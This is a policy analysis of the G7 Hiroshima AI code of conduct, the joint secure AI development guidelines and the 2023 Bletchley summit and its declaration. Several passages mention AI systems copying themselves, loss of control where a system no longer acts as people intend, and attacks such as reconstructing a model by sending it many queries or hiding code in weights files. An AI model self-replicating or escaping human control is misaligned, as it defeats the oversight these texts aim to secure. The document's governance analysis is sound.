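The G7 took a little over five months to turn the leaders' mandate into a finished code. In June, *G7, Generative AI and the 'Hiroshima AI process'* (Yao 2023) already suggested that the G7's response might be among the fastest to any emerging technology. A small group of governments with similar political systems could work through the same officials as at Takasaki, rely on the OECD for analysis and build on principles they had all accepted. *Securing the Future of GenAI* notes that the United States has long preferred to work through the G7, the OECD and GPAI because they are forums of like-minded democracies.

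Most of the companies then building frontier models were based in G7 countries, especially the United States. The G7 therefore included roughly the right governments to negotiate a first code for those companies. A broader forum would have taken longer and might well have dropped the references to democratic values, or kept them only as loosely as the G20 did in 2019.

China was the most important country absent from the negotiations. According to the OECD, it had published more AI research than either the United States or the EU since mid-2019. Its binding rules on generative AI services took effect in August 2023, while the G7 working group was still drafting. Chinese developers could still follow the G7 code, but their government had no part in writing it and no particular reason to promote it.

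The working group also included no developing countries, even though the G7 said repeatedly that it wanted AI to benefit them. India and Indonesia attended the Takasaki meeting but were not members of the group. The small membership may also have narrowed the content. *The Gender Code* (2025) observes that neither the guiding principles nor the code mentions gender. UNESCO, which has many more members, had devoted a whole policy area to it.

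Japan launched a Friends Group in May 2024 to widen support for the texts, and the group had 66 members by March 2026. Most of those governments had not helped write the texts they were endorsing.

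## What the G7 code and the joint security guidelines ask of developers

The G7 code is eight pages long, with a preamble and eleven numbered actions. Each action has a heading that nearly matches the guiding principle of the same number, followed by some paragraphs of detail. The two texts differ mostly in that detail. The guiding principles for developers call for testing without naming a particular danger, whereas the code lists seven kinds of risk for developers to consider.

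### Testing and mitigation before release

Under Action 1, the longest in the code, developers should have both their own staff and independent outsiders test their systems, using a combination of methods. The only method the G7 names is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. Developers should test in secure environments and at several points in a system's life, especially before release. They should then reduce the risks they find so that the system does not pose "unreasonable risks", document the work, and try to keep their datasets, processes and decisions traceable. The OECD AI Principles of 2019 already included the ideas of unreasonable risk and traceability.

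The list of risks was not. Under Action 1, developers should pay attention "as appropriate" to:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether a system makes them easier to design, obtain or use, including for non-state groups;
2. offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software;
3. dangers to health and safety, including from systems that use tools, control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure;
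4. models that copy themselves or train other models;
5. harm to individuals and communities, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy law;
6. threats to democratic values and human rights, such as disinformation;
7. a chain reaction in which one event badly affects a whole city, field of activity or community.

Testers can check for some of these risks before release. For instance, they can ask the model to find a flaw in a program or to copy its own files to a second computer. Discrimination and disinformation depend much more on who uses the system and for what, so testing before release can assess them only partly. The chain-reaction item doesn't specify a cause, and it is hard to see what test a developer would run for it.

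The cyber item includes a caveat that cyber capabilities may also have defensive uses and may be appropriate to include in a system. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps people who patch software as well as people who attack it. A developer who finds this ability in a model therefore still has to decide what to do about it, and Action 1 gives little guidance on that.

### Monitoring, public reporting and information sharing

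Under Action 2, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents, new risks and misuse after release, and act on what they find. The G7 also encourages them to keep records of reported incidents and to consider making it easier for users and outsiders to report problems, for example by paying a bounty for each flaw found.

Under Action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every "significant" new release and keep it up to date. The report should be clear enough for the businesses and people who use the system to interpret its output. Suggested contents include details of safety evaluations, the system's capabilities and limits, its effects on matters such as privacy and fairness, and the results of red-teaming. These are only examples, so a report without red-teaming results could still qualify. The G7 also left developers to decide which releases are significant.

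Under Action 4, developers should share information with one another and with governments, civil society and academia, including evaluation reports and information on dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to get round safeguards. Developers should also set up or join bodies that work on common standards and good practice. Action 4 fills one of the gaps in the OECD principles. However, sharing should "safeguard intellectual property rights", which a reluctant company could cite to justify withholding information.

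### Governance policies, security and provenance

Action 5 applies to the whole organisation, not to any single model. Under it, developers should adopt policies for managing risk, publish them, update them regularly and train staff to follow them. They should also have a process that makes someone accountable for finding and dealing with risks.

Action 6 covers physical and digital security. Developers should store and work with model weights in a suitably secure environment with limited access, assess their cybersecurity risks and have a process for managing vulnerabilities. They should also run a programme for detecting insider threats, such as an employee who tries to copy the weights. This programme should match the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. That is a sensible benchmark for a company with good security, but a company with poor protection for its trade secrets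 can meet it without securing its weights any better.

Action 7 deals with provenance, or where a piece of content came from. The G7 asks developers to mark AI-generated content where technically feasible, for instance with a watermark, a signal embedded in the content itself. The mark should identify the model or service but need not identify the user. Developers should also try to build tools that let people check whether content came from a particular system, and the G7 encourages them to tell users when they are dealing with AI.

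### Research, social priorities, standards and data

The remaining actions are looser. Action 8 is to prioritize safety research and tools for reducing risk, on subjects ranging from protecting children to the environmental effects of AI. Action 9 is to prioritize systems that address the world's greatest challenges, notably climate, health and education, and to support digital literacy.

In *G7 Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells doubts that most developers of generative AI could show that they follow Action 9. Developers could argue that a general-purpose model might help with any problem, including climate change, but if the G7 accepts that argument, every developer automatically meets Action 9.

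Action 10 encourages developers to help write international technical standards and, where appropriate, to use them. The standards could cover testing methods, watermarks, cybersecurity and public reporting. Action 11 encourages developers to manage the quality of their training data, reduce harmful bias and respect privacy and copyright. It ends with "Organizations should also comply with applicable legal frameworks". Sanchez-Graells objects that legal compliance should have been the starting point, since data protection and copyright law already bind companies.

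The code is weaker on training data than the principle it elaborates. The G7 said in principle 11 that appropriate transparency about training datasets "should also be supported", but the code lists transparency as one of several measures that developers "could" take.

### What carried over from the White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 seven US companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The American National Standards Institute's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House published the commitments in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), where it also promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct".

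Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists 20 governments that US officials consulted while developing the commitments, including all the other G7 countries. The G7 code's negotiators therefore came from governments that already knew the American text.

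The State Department's *US International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) says that the United States "internationalized and expanded on the voluntary commitments" through the Hiroshima Process.

The wording supports this account. Each of the eight commitments has a counterpart among Actions 1 to 4 and 6 to 9 of the code. Only Actions 5, 10 and 11, on governance policies, standards and data, lack a counterpart, though the companies had promised some work on standards and privacy. The code repeats almost unchanged the caveat about defensive uses of cyber capabilities, the comparison with trade secrets, and the rule that provenance data need not identify the user. The companies were also to consider weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use", a phrase that appears in the code without the comma after "design".

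The drafters changed the verbs much more than the nouns.

| Subject | White House commitments, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed risks | Companies "will ensure that they give significant attention" to them | Organisations "commit to devote attention" to them "as appropriate" |
| Rewards for finding flaws | Companies "commit to establishing" them | Organisations "are encouraged to consider" them |
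| Reports on new models | Companies "commit to publish" them | Organisations "should" publish them |
| Shared standards and practices | Companies "commit to establish or join" a forum | Organisations "should establish or join mechanisms" |
| Tools to identify a system's output | Companies "will also develop" them | Organisations "should also endeavor to develop" them |

The G7's wording is weaker in every row. The White House had already softened some of the language in the September version of its commitments, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), under which companies were to consider the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is close to the G7's "as appropriate".

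The G7 had a reason to go further because its audience was different. Seven large companies had agreed to the July text for themselves, and each knew what it could deliver. The G7 wrote its code for any organisation that develops advanced AI, including universities and public bodies, and a university laboratory may have no money for bounties.

The G7 also added nuclear weapons, models that train other models, threats to democracy and chain reactions to the list of risks. The companies had promised to mark only audio and visual content, but Action 7 covers all content, including text.

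The scope also differs. The July commitments on particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then released, and the White House named GPT-4, Claude 2 and three others as the benchmark. In September the White House changed the benchmark to each signatory's own most advanced model, so a company behind the leaders would still have to test its next big model. The G7 used neither benchmark and referred only to "the most advanced AI systems".

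### Why organisations "commit" in a text they did not sign

Actions 1 and 8 of the G7 code use the phrase "organizations commit to", and Action 1 also refers to "organizations making these commitments". This wording is puzzling because the governments that issued the code could commit only themselves, so publishing it did not commit any organisation to anything.

The White House text offers a good explanation for the commitment language in Action 1 of the G7 code. It regularly used the phrase "companies making this commitment", which made sense because the companies had made one. The guiding principles that the G7 issued on the same day as the code contain neither such language nor the detailed list of risks. In the code, the phrase therefore appears alongside the material that most closely follows the American text. In Action 8, organisations commit to "work to proactively manage the risks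 of advanced AI systems" so that people can enjoy the benefits, which closely follows the last sentence of the companies' commitment on research.

Borrowing from the White House text only partly explains the G7 code's wording. The code turns most of the companies' other promises into "should" or something weaker, so its drafters could have changed the verb here too. Action 6 also includes "a commitment to have in place a vulnerability management process", which has no equivalent in the White House text.

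The drafters may also have been writing for organisations that would endorse the code later. The preamble mentions organisations that "may endorse" it, and "organizations commit to" would be accurate for them. At least one company, Inflection, read it that way. Inflection had signed the White House commitments in July, and its *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* says that the code "commits us" to high standards and extends those commitments from the United States to the world. Most likely the drafters took the language from the American text and left it in these places because it would suit future endorsers. For a company that has not endorsed the code, "organizations commit to" has no more force than "should".

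### How strong the wording is

The verbs in the code fall into a rough order of strength.

| Wording | Where it appears | What it applies to, for example |
|---|---|---|
| "commit to" or "a commitment to" | Actions 1, 6 and 8 | Paying attention to the seven risks |
| "are expected to" | Action 5 | Disclosing governance policies |
| "should" | Actions 1 to 7, 9 and 11 | Publishing transparency reports |
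| "should seek to" or "should endeavor to" | Actions 1 and 7 | Making datasets and decisions traceable |
| "are encouraged to" | Actions 2, 7, 8, 10 and 11 | Sharing research on reducing risk |
| "may" or "could" | Actions 6 and 11 | Using training techniques that protect privacy |

None of these verbs creates a legal duty, so their order shows only how firmly the G7 urged each step. Qualifiers such as "as appropriate", "where feasible" and "commensurate to the risks" further weaken many of the stronger verbs. The step itself also matters, because the strongest verb in Action 1 applies to paying attention to risks, which demands very little of a developer.

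Suppose two companies each finish a large language model and want to follow Action 1. The first company spends three months on tests. It gives outside biologists a version of the model without safeguards, to find out how much the model could help someone who bypassed them. It decides beforehand which results would delay the release, and it repeats the tests after each major round of training.

The second company runs published sets of questions on chemistry and hacking three times in the final two weeks. It pays a consultant for two days of red-teaming on the finished product, adds a filter that blocks the worst answers, and writes a short record of the work. It decides that self-copying is not a relevant risk for a chatbot and does not test for it.

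Both companies have used internal and external testers, more than one method and several checkpoints. Both have considered the listed risks "as appropriate", reduced the ones they found and documented what they did. The first company will know far more about its model, but the second can also reasonably claim to have followed Action 1. A company that tested only after release, or used no external testers, would clearly fall short. Action 1 therefore sets a minimum, but it is a low one for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

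### What the code leaves out

The G7 set no capability thresholds. A threshold is a measured level of model ability at which a developer must take some further precaution, such as the ability to guide a novice through most of the steps in making a pathogen. Without one, two developers can get the same test result and draw opposite conclusions from it. Sanchez-Graells makes a similar complaint about the whole text, that the G7 tells organisations to act in proportion to risk but gives them no method for grading it.

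There is also no clear duty to stop. The closest the G7 comes is a sentence in the preamble saying that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". Read literally, this is stronger than anything in the eleven actions. But the G7 does not say how large a risk must be to count as substantial, how that differs from the "unreasonable risks" of Action 1, or what a developer should do if the risk is discovered when a model is already running.

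The G7 code also sets no deadlines. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability should share the information, but the code does not specify how soon. It also does not specify whether a transparency report should come out before the model, with it, or some months later.

Finally, nobody has the job of judging compliance. The G7 encouraged organisations to assess themselves and promised to develop monitoring tools, and the first public company reports followed in April 2025. The White House commitments had the same weakness. They did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, as an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) pointed out in July. Habuka and Socol de la Osa add that the code offers no route to redress for people harmed by an advanced AI system, and suggest that G7 members discuss low-cost dispute resolution and a lighter burden of proof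 for victims.

### The principles for all AI actors

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, a two-page text that ministers added in December, covers organisations that deploy or use advanced AI without developing it. The October version of the eleven developer principles already included a sentence applying them to all AI actors, so extending them in December changed less than it seems to.

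Under the twelfth principle, the main addition, AI actors should look for ways to improve their own and, where appropriate, other people's digital literacy, training and awareness, including awareness of how advanced AI can worsen risks such as disinformation. The G7 also encourages them to cooperate and share information about new risks and vulnerabilities.

The G7 did not write a second code to elaborate these principles, so deployers have only the principles, without the detail that developers got. It also did not settle who should do what when several organisations share a system. Habuka and Socol de la Osa want a future version of the code to cover deployers and users, and governments to work out how to divide responsibility and liability among them.

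### The Guidelines for Secure AI System Development

Four weeks after the G7 published its code, cybersecurity agencies led by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a much more practical text, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. It carries the names of 23 agencies from 18 countries: the G7 members plus Australia, Chile, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Israel, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore and South Korea. Security Magazine's *DHS CISA release joint guidelines for secure AI system development* described the guidelines as the first of their kind to be agreed globally, a generous description given that no Chinese or Indian agency is listed.

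Seventeen organisations contributed to the joint security guidelines, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and several research centres. The agencies listed the Hiroshima texts as further reading, and the NCSC presented the guidelines as building on the Bletchley summit.

The guidelines cover only security, but they apply to every kind of machine learning, from frontier models to a small firm's spam filter. The agencies wrote mainly for "providers", the organisations that put an AI system on the market under their own name, including those that build on someone else's model. They argue that providers should take responsibility for security because users seldom know enough about a system to judge the risks. The advice follows four stages of a system's life.

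At the design stage, the joint security guidelines ask providers to work out who might attack the system and what would happen if an attack succeeded. Providers should weigh security when choosing a model and give the system no more access than it needs. They should treat a model obtained from outside as untrusted code, and scan and isolate it before use, because a weights file can hide code that runs on the provider's computers.

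**Secure development.** Providers should check their suppliers, track their models, data and prompts, and be able to restore a clean version after an attack. They should also document where training data came from, how the model might fail, and any engineering shortcuts they will have to fix later.

For secure deployment, the joint security guidelines ask providers to protect the model and the computers it runs on, prepare incident plans and keep offline backups. They also ask providers to release a system only after a security evaluation, such as red-teaming, and to tell users about its known limitations.

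**Secure operation and maintenance.** Under the joint security guidelines, providers should monitor the system's behaviour for changes, log inputs where privacy law allows, and install updates automatically by default. They should also test major updates as they would new versions, and share what they learn from attacks.

The joint security guidelines differ most clearly from Action 6 of the G7 code on how to protect a model. Under Action 6, developers should secure the weights with "appropriate" access controls. The guidelines advise controls on the query interface, because an attacker without the weights can sometimes reconstruct what a model does by sending it enough queries and using the answers. Action 6 does not mention controls to detect and block such attempts.

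The joint security guidelines also advise providers to compute a cryptographic hash of the model's files as soon as training ends. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. Customers can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one to see whether anybody has tampered with the files. An outsider could check in a few minutes whether a company had followed this advice. That would be harder for the "robust security controls" in the heading of Action 6 of the G7 code, because the phrase could cover many different measures.

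Even so, the guidelines are precise mainly in comparison with the G7 code. The agencies set no numerical standards and did not say which attackers, such as criminals or a foreign intelligence service, a frontier developer should be able to keep out. They left providers to match the advice to their own "use cases and threat profile". The G7 code is also better on insider threats, on which the guidelines have no separate advice. The agencies expressly left tests for safety and fairness out of scope, so the guidelines do not make Action 1 any clearer about dangerous capabilities.

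SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated old security advice. This is partly fair, since backups and supplier checks are not new ideas and the agencies based the text on existing guidance for software. But the advice on weights, prompts and query interfaces is specific to AI, and the familiar advice is useful because security engineers already know how to carry it out.

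### Whether the code is too vague

Habuka and Socol de la Osa support the Hiroshima Process but conclude that the code's "lack of specificity" limits its practical use. They would add a shared vocabulary, categories of risk, standard formats for transparency reports and incident sharing, and common audit procedures. Sanchez-Graells is harsher and would cut the eleven principles to about five, arguing that some overlap and others are only aspirations. But Sanchez-Graells still finds value in the code's detailed parts, such as the list of risks in Action 1 and the suggested report contents in Action 3.

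*Securing the Future of GenAI* notes that the G7 code is more specific than many sets of AI principles about who is responsible and what they should do, and suggests that this helped companies adopt it quickly.

Defenders of the code's vague parts usually argue that governments with such different approaches to regulation could not have agreed on anything tighter. Sanchez-Graells takes the joint support of the EU and the UK as a sign of how much leeway the code leaves, but a defender can cite that support as the code's main achievement.

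The security guidelines complicate this defence, since all the G7 countries and eleven others agreed to something more specific within weeks. However, the agencies had an easier task, because they could draw on decades of practice in protecting software and their advice did not address whether a country should have an AI law. Testing for dangerous capabilities had no such history. In July 2023 the White House and the companies called it "an open area of scientific inquiry", so a detailed testing method written that October might have been out of date within a year.

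The state of the science is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but it does little to justify the softer verbs, since seven leading developers had already accepted firmer ones in July. It also does not explain why the G7 did not ask developers to announce in advance which test results would make them hold a model back. Each developer could have chosen its own tests and limits, and no government would have had to change its laws.

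## The Bletchley Declaration and who took part in it

The United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, two days after the G7 published its code. The summit had a narrower scope than the Hiroshima Process, because the organisers wanted to discuss only the most dangerous capabilities of frontier AI. But more countries took part, including China, India and three from Africa.

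### How the UK prepared the summit

On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit:

1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action;
2. a process for continuing to work together internationally;
3. measures that individual organisations should take;
4. areas for joint safety research, including how to evaluate models;
5. a demonstration that safe development would let people everywhere use AI for good.

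The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited the agenda to two kinds of risk. These were misuse, such as a criminal using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, in which an advanced system no longer acts as people intend. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to national governments and to existing international work by groups such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7.

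The organisers planned for about 100 participants. Matt Clifford, one of two representatives Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had appointed to prepare the summit, said numbers were limited because the venue was small and the discussion needed a tight focus, as UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported. About 150 people came. For people not attending, the government took questions on social media and held events in October with four institutions, including the Royal Society and the trade association techUK.

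In the last week of October the UK government also published a discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, on which eight outside experts had commented. Its most useful finding for the summit was that developers could predict fairly well how a larger model would do on average, but not which particular abilities it would gain, and that users often found abilities that tests before release had missed. Officials were more cautious about loss of control, which they called a hypothetical and much disputed risk. It would require AI systems to gain some control over something like a country's armed forces or financial system.

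### The "Emerging Processes" guidance

On 27 October, three days before the G7 published its code, the UK government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a much more detailed text on what developers might do. Six of its nine processes, including red-teaming, security and marking AI-generated content, cover subjects on which companies had made commitments to the White House in July. The other three are monitoring for misuse, auditing training data and "responsible capability scaling".

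Responsible capability scaling is the most important of the nine. A developer that adopted all of it would:

1. assess a model's risks before training it, and again before release;
2. set risk thresholds in advance, defined by test results clear enough that different observers would agree on whether the model had crossed one;
3. commit to particular safeguards for each threshold;
4. prepare to pause development or release if the model reached a threshold before those safeguards were ready;
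5. tell the relevant authorities when a model reached a threshold, and again before release.

The guidance also suggests setting a lower warning threshold, so that a developer has time to act before a model reaches the dangerous threshold. Suppose a company decides that if a model can break into well-defended networks, it will not release the model without strict checks on who uses it. The company could start building those checks when a model first breaks into poorly defended networks.

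The UK, a G7 member, published this description of thresholds and pauses just before the code appeared, so the G7 can hardly have left them out because nobody knew how to describe them. But the UK did not require them either. Officials called the guidance "a potential menu" and said it was not government policy. They also warned that no set of tests was likely to detect every risk reliably.

### How the company policies scored

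The government had asked leading developers to publish their own policies in the same nine areas. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so before the summit.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues quickly compared the guidance with all of these policies except Inflection's. They divided the guidance into 42 practices and gave each company two points for each practice it clearly met, one for each it might have met and none for each it failed to meet. At least two of the 15 researchers checked each score.

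| Company | Score | Main weakness found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Little on collecting and auditing training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Had not yet published a policy on capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Had not yet published its scaling policy |
| Amazon | 58% | No commitment to outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | Weak on securing model weights and preventing misuse |

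None of the six met the practices of inviting outsiders to examine their training data or preparing to withdraw a model quickly in the worst case. All of them met the practice of conducting safety research, which the reviewers took as a sign that this practice was too vague.

The percentages are a rough guide at best. They measure what companies wrote, not what they did, and a promise to label images counts as much as a plan to pause training. Meta's low score partly reflects its decision to release model weights openly, which rules out many of the listed safeguards against misuse. The most informative result is that only Anthropic had published a scaling policy.

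The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, concluded in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) that none of the policies was "close to adequate", though some were much better than others. It also criticised the government's requests for omitting independent risk assessments. The blog post *On the UK Summit* was more positive about the exercise, because outsiders could now compare the companies and press them to improve. More companies later published such policies, and by December 2025 twelve had a frontier safety policy, according to the updated version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (first published in 2024).

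### Two days of meetings

On the first day, ministers, company executives, academics and campaigners split into eight roundtables, four on risks and four on what to do about them. The chairs' summaries, which the UK government published as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), are franker than the declaration.

The group on loss of control, led by Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, concluded that the models of 2023 posed no existential risk. It also found too little evidence to rule out such a risk from later models, and thought that governments might need to restrict or even pause some development. The group on AI in society thought frontier AI already posed "an existential threat to democracy" and to human rights. A group led by the UK's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wanted companies to improve their safety policies within months, but did not regard those policies as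 a substitute for regulation. The summaries do not identify who held which view.

The second day was much smaller. Sunak led one session for a few governments and another that also included the leading companies. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN as attending the first session in person, and Japan, South Korea and Singapore as joining by video. The session with companies produced the testing statement. Donelan and the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, held parallel meetings with other ministers, some of whom worried about deepfakes in the following year's elections.

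### The text of the declaration

The governments had agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. Its early paragraphs cover AI in general. They welcome AI's benefits for health, education and the climate, and describe problems such as bias and threats to privacy as "critically important". The declaration then turns to frontier AI.

The Declaration's definition of frontier AI fits narrow systems poorly. Read strictly, it requires a narrow system to "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, but it is unclear how anyone would compare a program that designs proteins with a chatbot. The governments probably wanted to be able to discuss dangerous narrow tools later and did not work out a test for them.

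The Bletchley Declaration names "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as sources of substantial risk. The second means that a system pursues something other than what people wanted. The participating governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse.

The declaration's best-known sentence recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Governments had not described the risk so strongly in the OECD or G7 texts. Yet the sentence gives no probability or date for such harm, and the words "existential" and "extinction" appear nowhere in the declaration. Governments that worried only about terrorists using a chatbot could sign it alongside those that feared losing control of AI altogether.

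According to the declaration, developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, especially when their systems are unusually powerful and potentially harmful. Developers should meet this responsibility through safety testing, evaluations and other suitable measures. The governments also encouraged "context-appropriate transparency" about plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. They did not specify who should run the tests or whether a bad result should stop a release.

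The governments set themselves a two-part agenda. One part is to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. The other is to build "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each country writes its own. These policies cover company transparency, evaluation metrics, testing tools and expertise within government.

### What the governments promised

In the declaration, the governments affirmed that people should design and use AI safely, that AI's wider problems are urgent, that the risks of frontier AI need better understanding, and that developers bear special responsibility. These statements record a shared opinion and do not commit any government to action.

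In the Bletchley Declaration, the participants made four resolutions, all about cooperation or research. They resolved to work together on AI's broad risks through existing forums, to intensify cooperation on frontier risks, to support an international network of safety research, and to sustain a global dialogue while continuing that research. They also looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

The declaration left nearly everything that might have changed a country's laws to that country. Governments "should consider the importance of" regulation that favours innovation and is proportionate to the risk, and they could classify risks according to national circumstances. They only noted the relevance of common principles and codes of conduct. Even on frontier risks, they promised to act "as appropriate". A government could have kept every promise in the text by joining later summits, paying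 for some research and adopting a modest policy of its own.

Some early reports overstated the declaration. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* described an agreement among 27 governments to test models before and after release. The testing plan was in the separate statement, not the declaration, and only ten countries and the EU supported it.

### Who took part, and the argument over China

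Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed the declaration:

- **Europe:** France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, as well as the EU itself
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- **The Middle East and Türkiye:** Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
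- **The Americas:** Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States
- **Africa:** Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda

The participating countries together had most of the world's people and economic output, as a minister pointed out in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Russia, which had supported the G20 principles in 2019, was not among them.

New Zealand was on the list of confirmed attendees but not on the declaration's original list of countries. It joined the declaration on 23 October 2024. In *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, the minister responsible, Judith Collins, described joining as complementing a ministerial statement on AI safety that New Zealand had signed in Seoul that May.

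Participants varied in rank. US Vice President Kamala Harris, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) noted that the French president and the German chancellor did not. China sent officials from its science ministry.

China's presence mattered because the country had its own frontier developers and had taken no part in the G7 texts. A dangerous model released in one country can harm people in another, so an understanding that left out either the United States or China would have been plainly incomplete. The chair's summary of the summit records that many participants wanted to "look beyond traditional groupings" and work with those who held different views.

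British critics, including Sunak's predecessor Liz Truss, wanted China's invitation withdrawn because they did not trust Beijing. Sunak replied that any serious AI strategy had to include an attempt to engage all the leading AI powers. In practice, the organisers compromised. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences as attendees, and Yi Zeng of the academy chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances. But China was not among the governments that The National named for Sunak's session on the second day, and it did not join the testing statement.

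Under this arrangement, China agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but was given no part in testing American models. The arrangement also limited the agreement's value, since the Chinese government promised nothing about testing models made in China.

### China's initiative and the UN advisory body

China had put forward its own text two weeks earlier, when President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, the country's programme of overseas investment. China's UN ambassador sent the text to Guterres in a letter dated 23 October.

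*Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has a fair amount in common with the declaration. Both call for AI that puts people first, warn against misuse, favour risk-based policies and promise help to developing countries. They differ mostly on questions of power between states.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration | China's initiative |
|---|---|---|
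| Scope | Mainly frontier AI | All AI, including military uses |
| Human control | Notes possible "issues of control" | Developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |
| Open-source AI | Not mentioned | Countries should share AI on open-source terms |
| Rivalry between states | Not mentioned | Opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" |
| Where to cooperate | Existing forums and further summits | Discussions within the UN on a new international institution |

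The passage on coercive measures is clearly aimed at US export controls on advanced chips, which Washington had tightened the day before Xi spoke. "Exclusive groups" could easily refer to the G7. The Chinese wording on human control is the firmer of the two, but it gives no more detail on how a developer would achieve that control.

Chinese diplomacy and the Bletchley discussions differed on open release. Yi Zeng's roundtable warned that nobody can withdraw an openly released model if it proves dangerous. He was summarising a discussion among people from many countries, so this was not China's official view.

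Guterres launched the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October. It had 39 members, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN policy, and they served as individuals, not as government representatives. They came from universities, companies, campaign groups and governments, and included people from Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Their first task was to make preliminary recommendations by the end of 2023, which would feed into UN negotiations on a Global Digital Compact the following September.

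The advisory body started from different concerns. In *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, Guterres emphasised that a handful of companies and countries held most of the expertise, which could widen the gap between rich and poor. He spoke about disinformation, bias, surveillance and fraud, and chose not to go into "a host of doomsday scenarios".

The three efforts did not formally compete. An advisory body of individuals could not commit any state. China could sign the declaration without giving up its wish for a UN institution because the declaration refers only to "existing international fora" and future summits. The governments at Bletchley did not decide which body should lead.

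### Frontier risk and present harm

Critics of the summit most often objected that the UK had chosen the wrong risks. On 30 October more than 100 organisations, including trade unions and human rights groups, published an open letter to Sunak. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) quotes the letter's complaint that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" in favour of speculative dangers. Civil society participants at the summit made a similar case in their *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), citing software that sets workers' pay, automated decisions on social benefits, and biometric checks in schools and at borders.

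Critics also feared that discussion of frontier AI would delay laws on harms that were well understood. An academic quoted in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* said governments should not use frontier AI "as an excuse" to avoid regulating today's systems.

The organisers replied that other bodies were already dealing with these harms and that a two-day meeting needed a subject of its own. They also argued that work on one set of risks does not rule out work on the other. The first reply is reasonable internationally, since the Council of Europe was then negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. It is less convincing within the UK, which had chosen to rely on existing regulators and planned no AI statute.

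*On the UK Summit* instead criticized the declaration for neglecting existential risk. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *UK National Academies joint statement on the UK's AI Safety Summit* called for action on both immediate and longer-term harms.

A government can test models for dangerous biological capabilities while its courts hear discrimination cases, so much of the dispute was about attention and political will. But the two sides also disagreed about evidence. People harmed by a benefits algorithm can be counted, whereas in 2023 the case for worrying about loss of control rested mainly on forecasts of what later models would do. Those who took that risk seriously replied that waiting for the same kind of proof might mean waiting too long. The Bletchley Declaration did not settle the argument, though it discussed present harms in only one paragraph and focused its agenda on frontier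 risks.

### Seats, companies and poorer countries

The complaint that civil society had few seats was only partly right about the first day. The attendee list includes 46 academic and civil society bodies, more than the 40 companies and industry groups. The 46 included the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which all work on present harms. However, most were universities, research institutes and learned societies, and no trade union was on the list.

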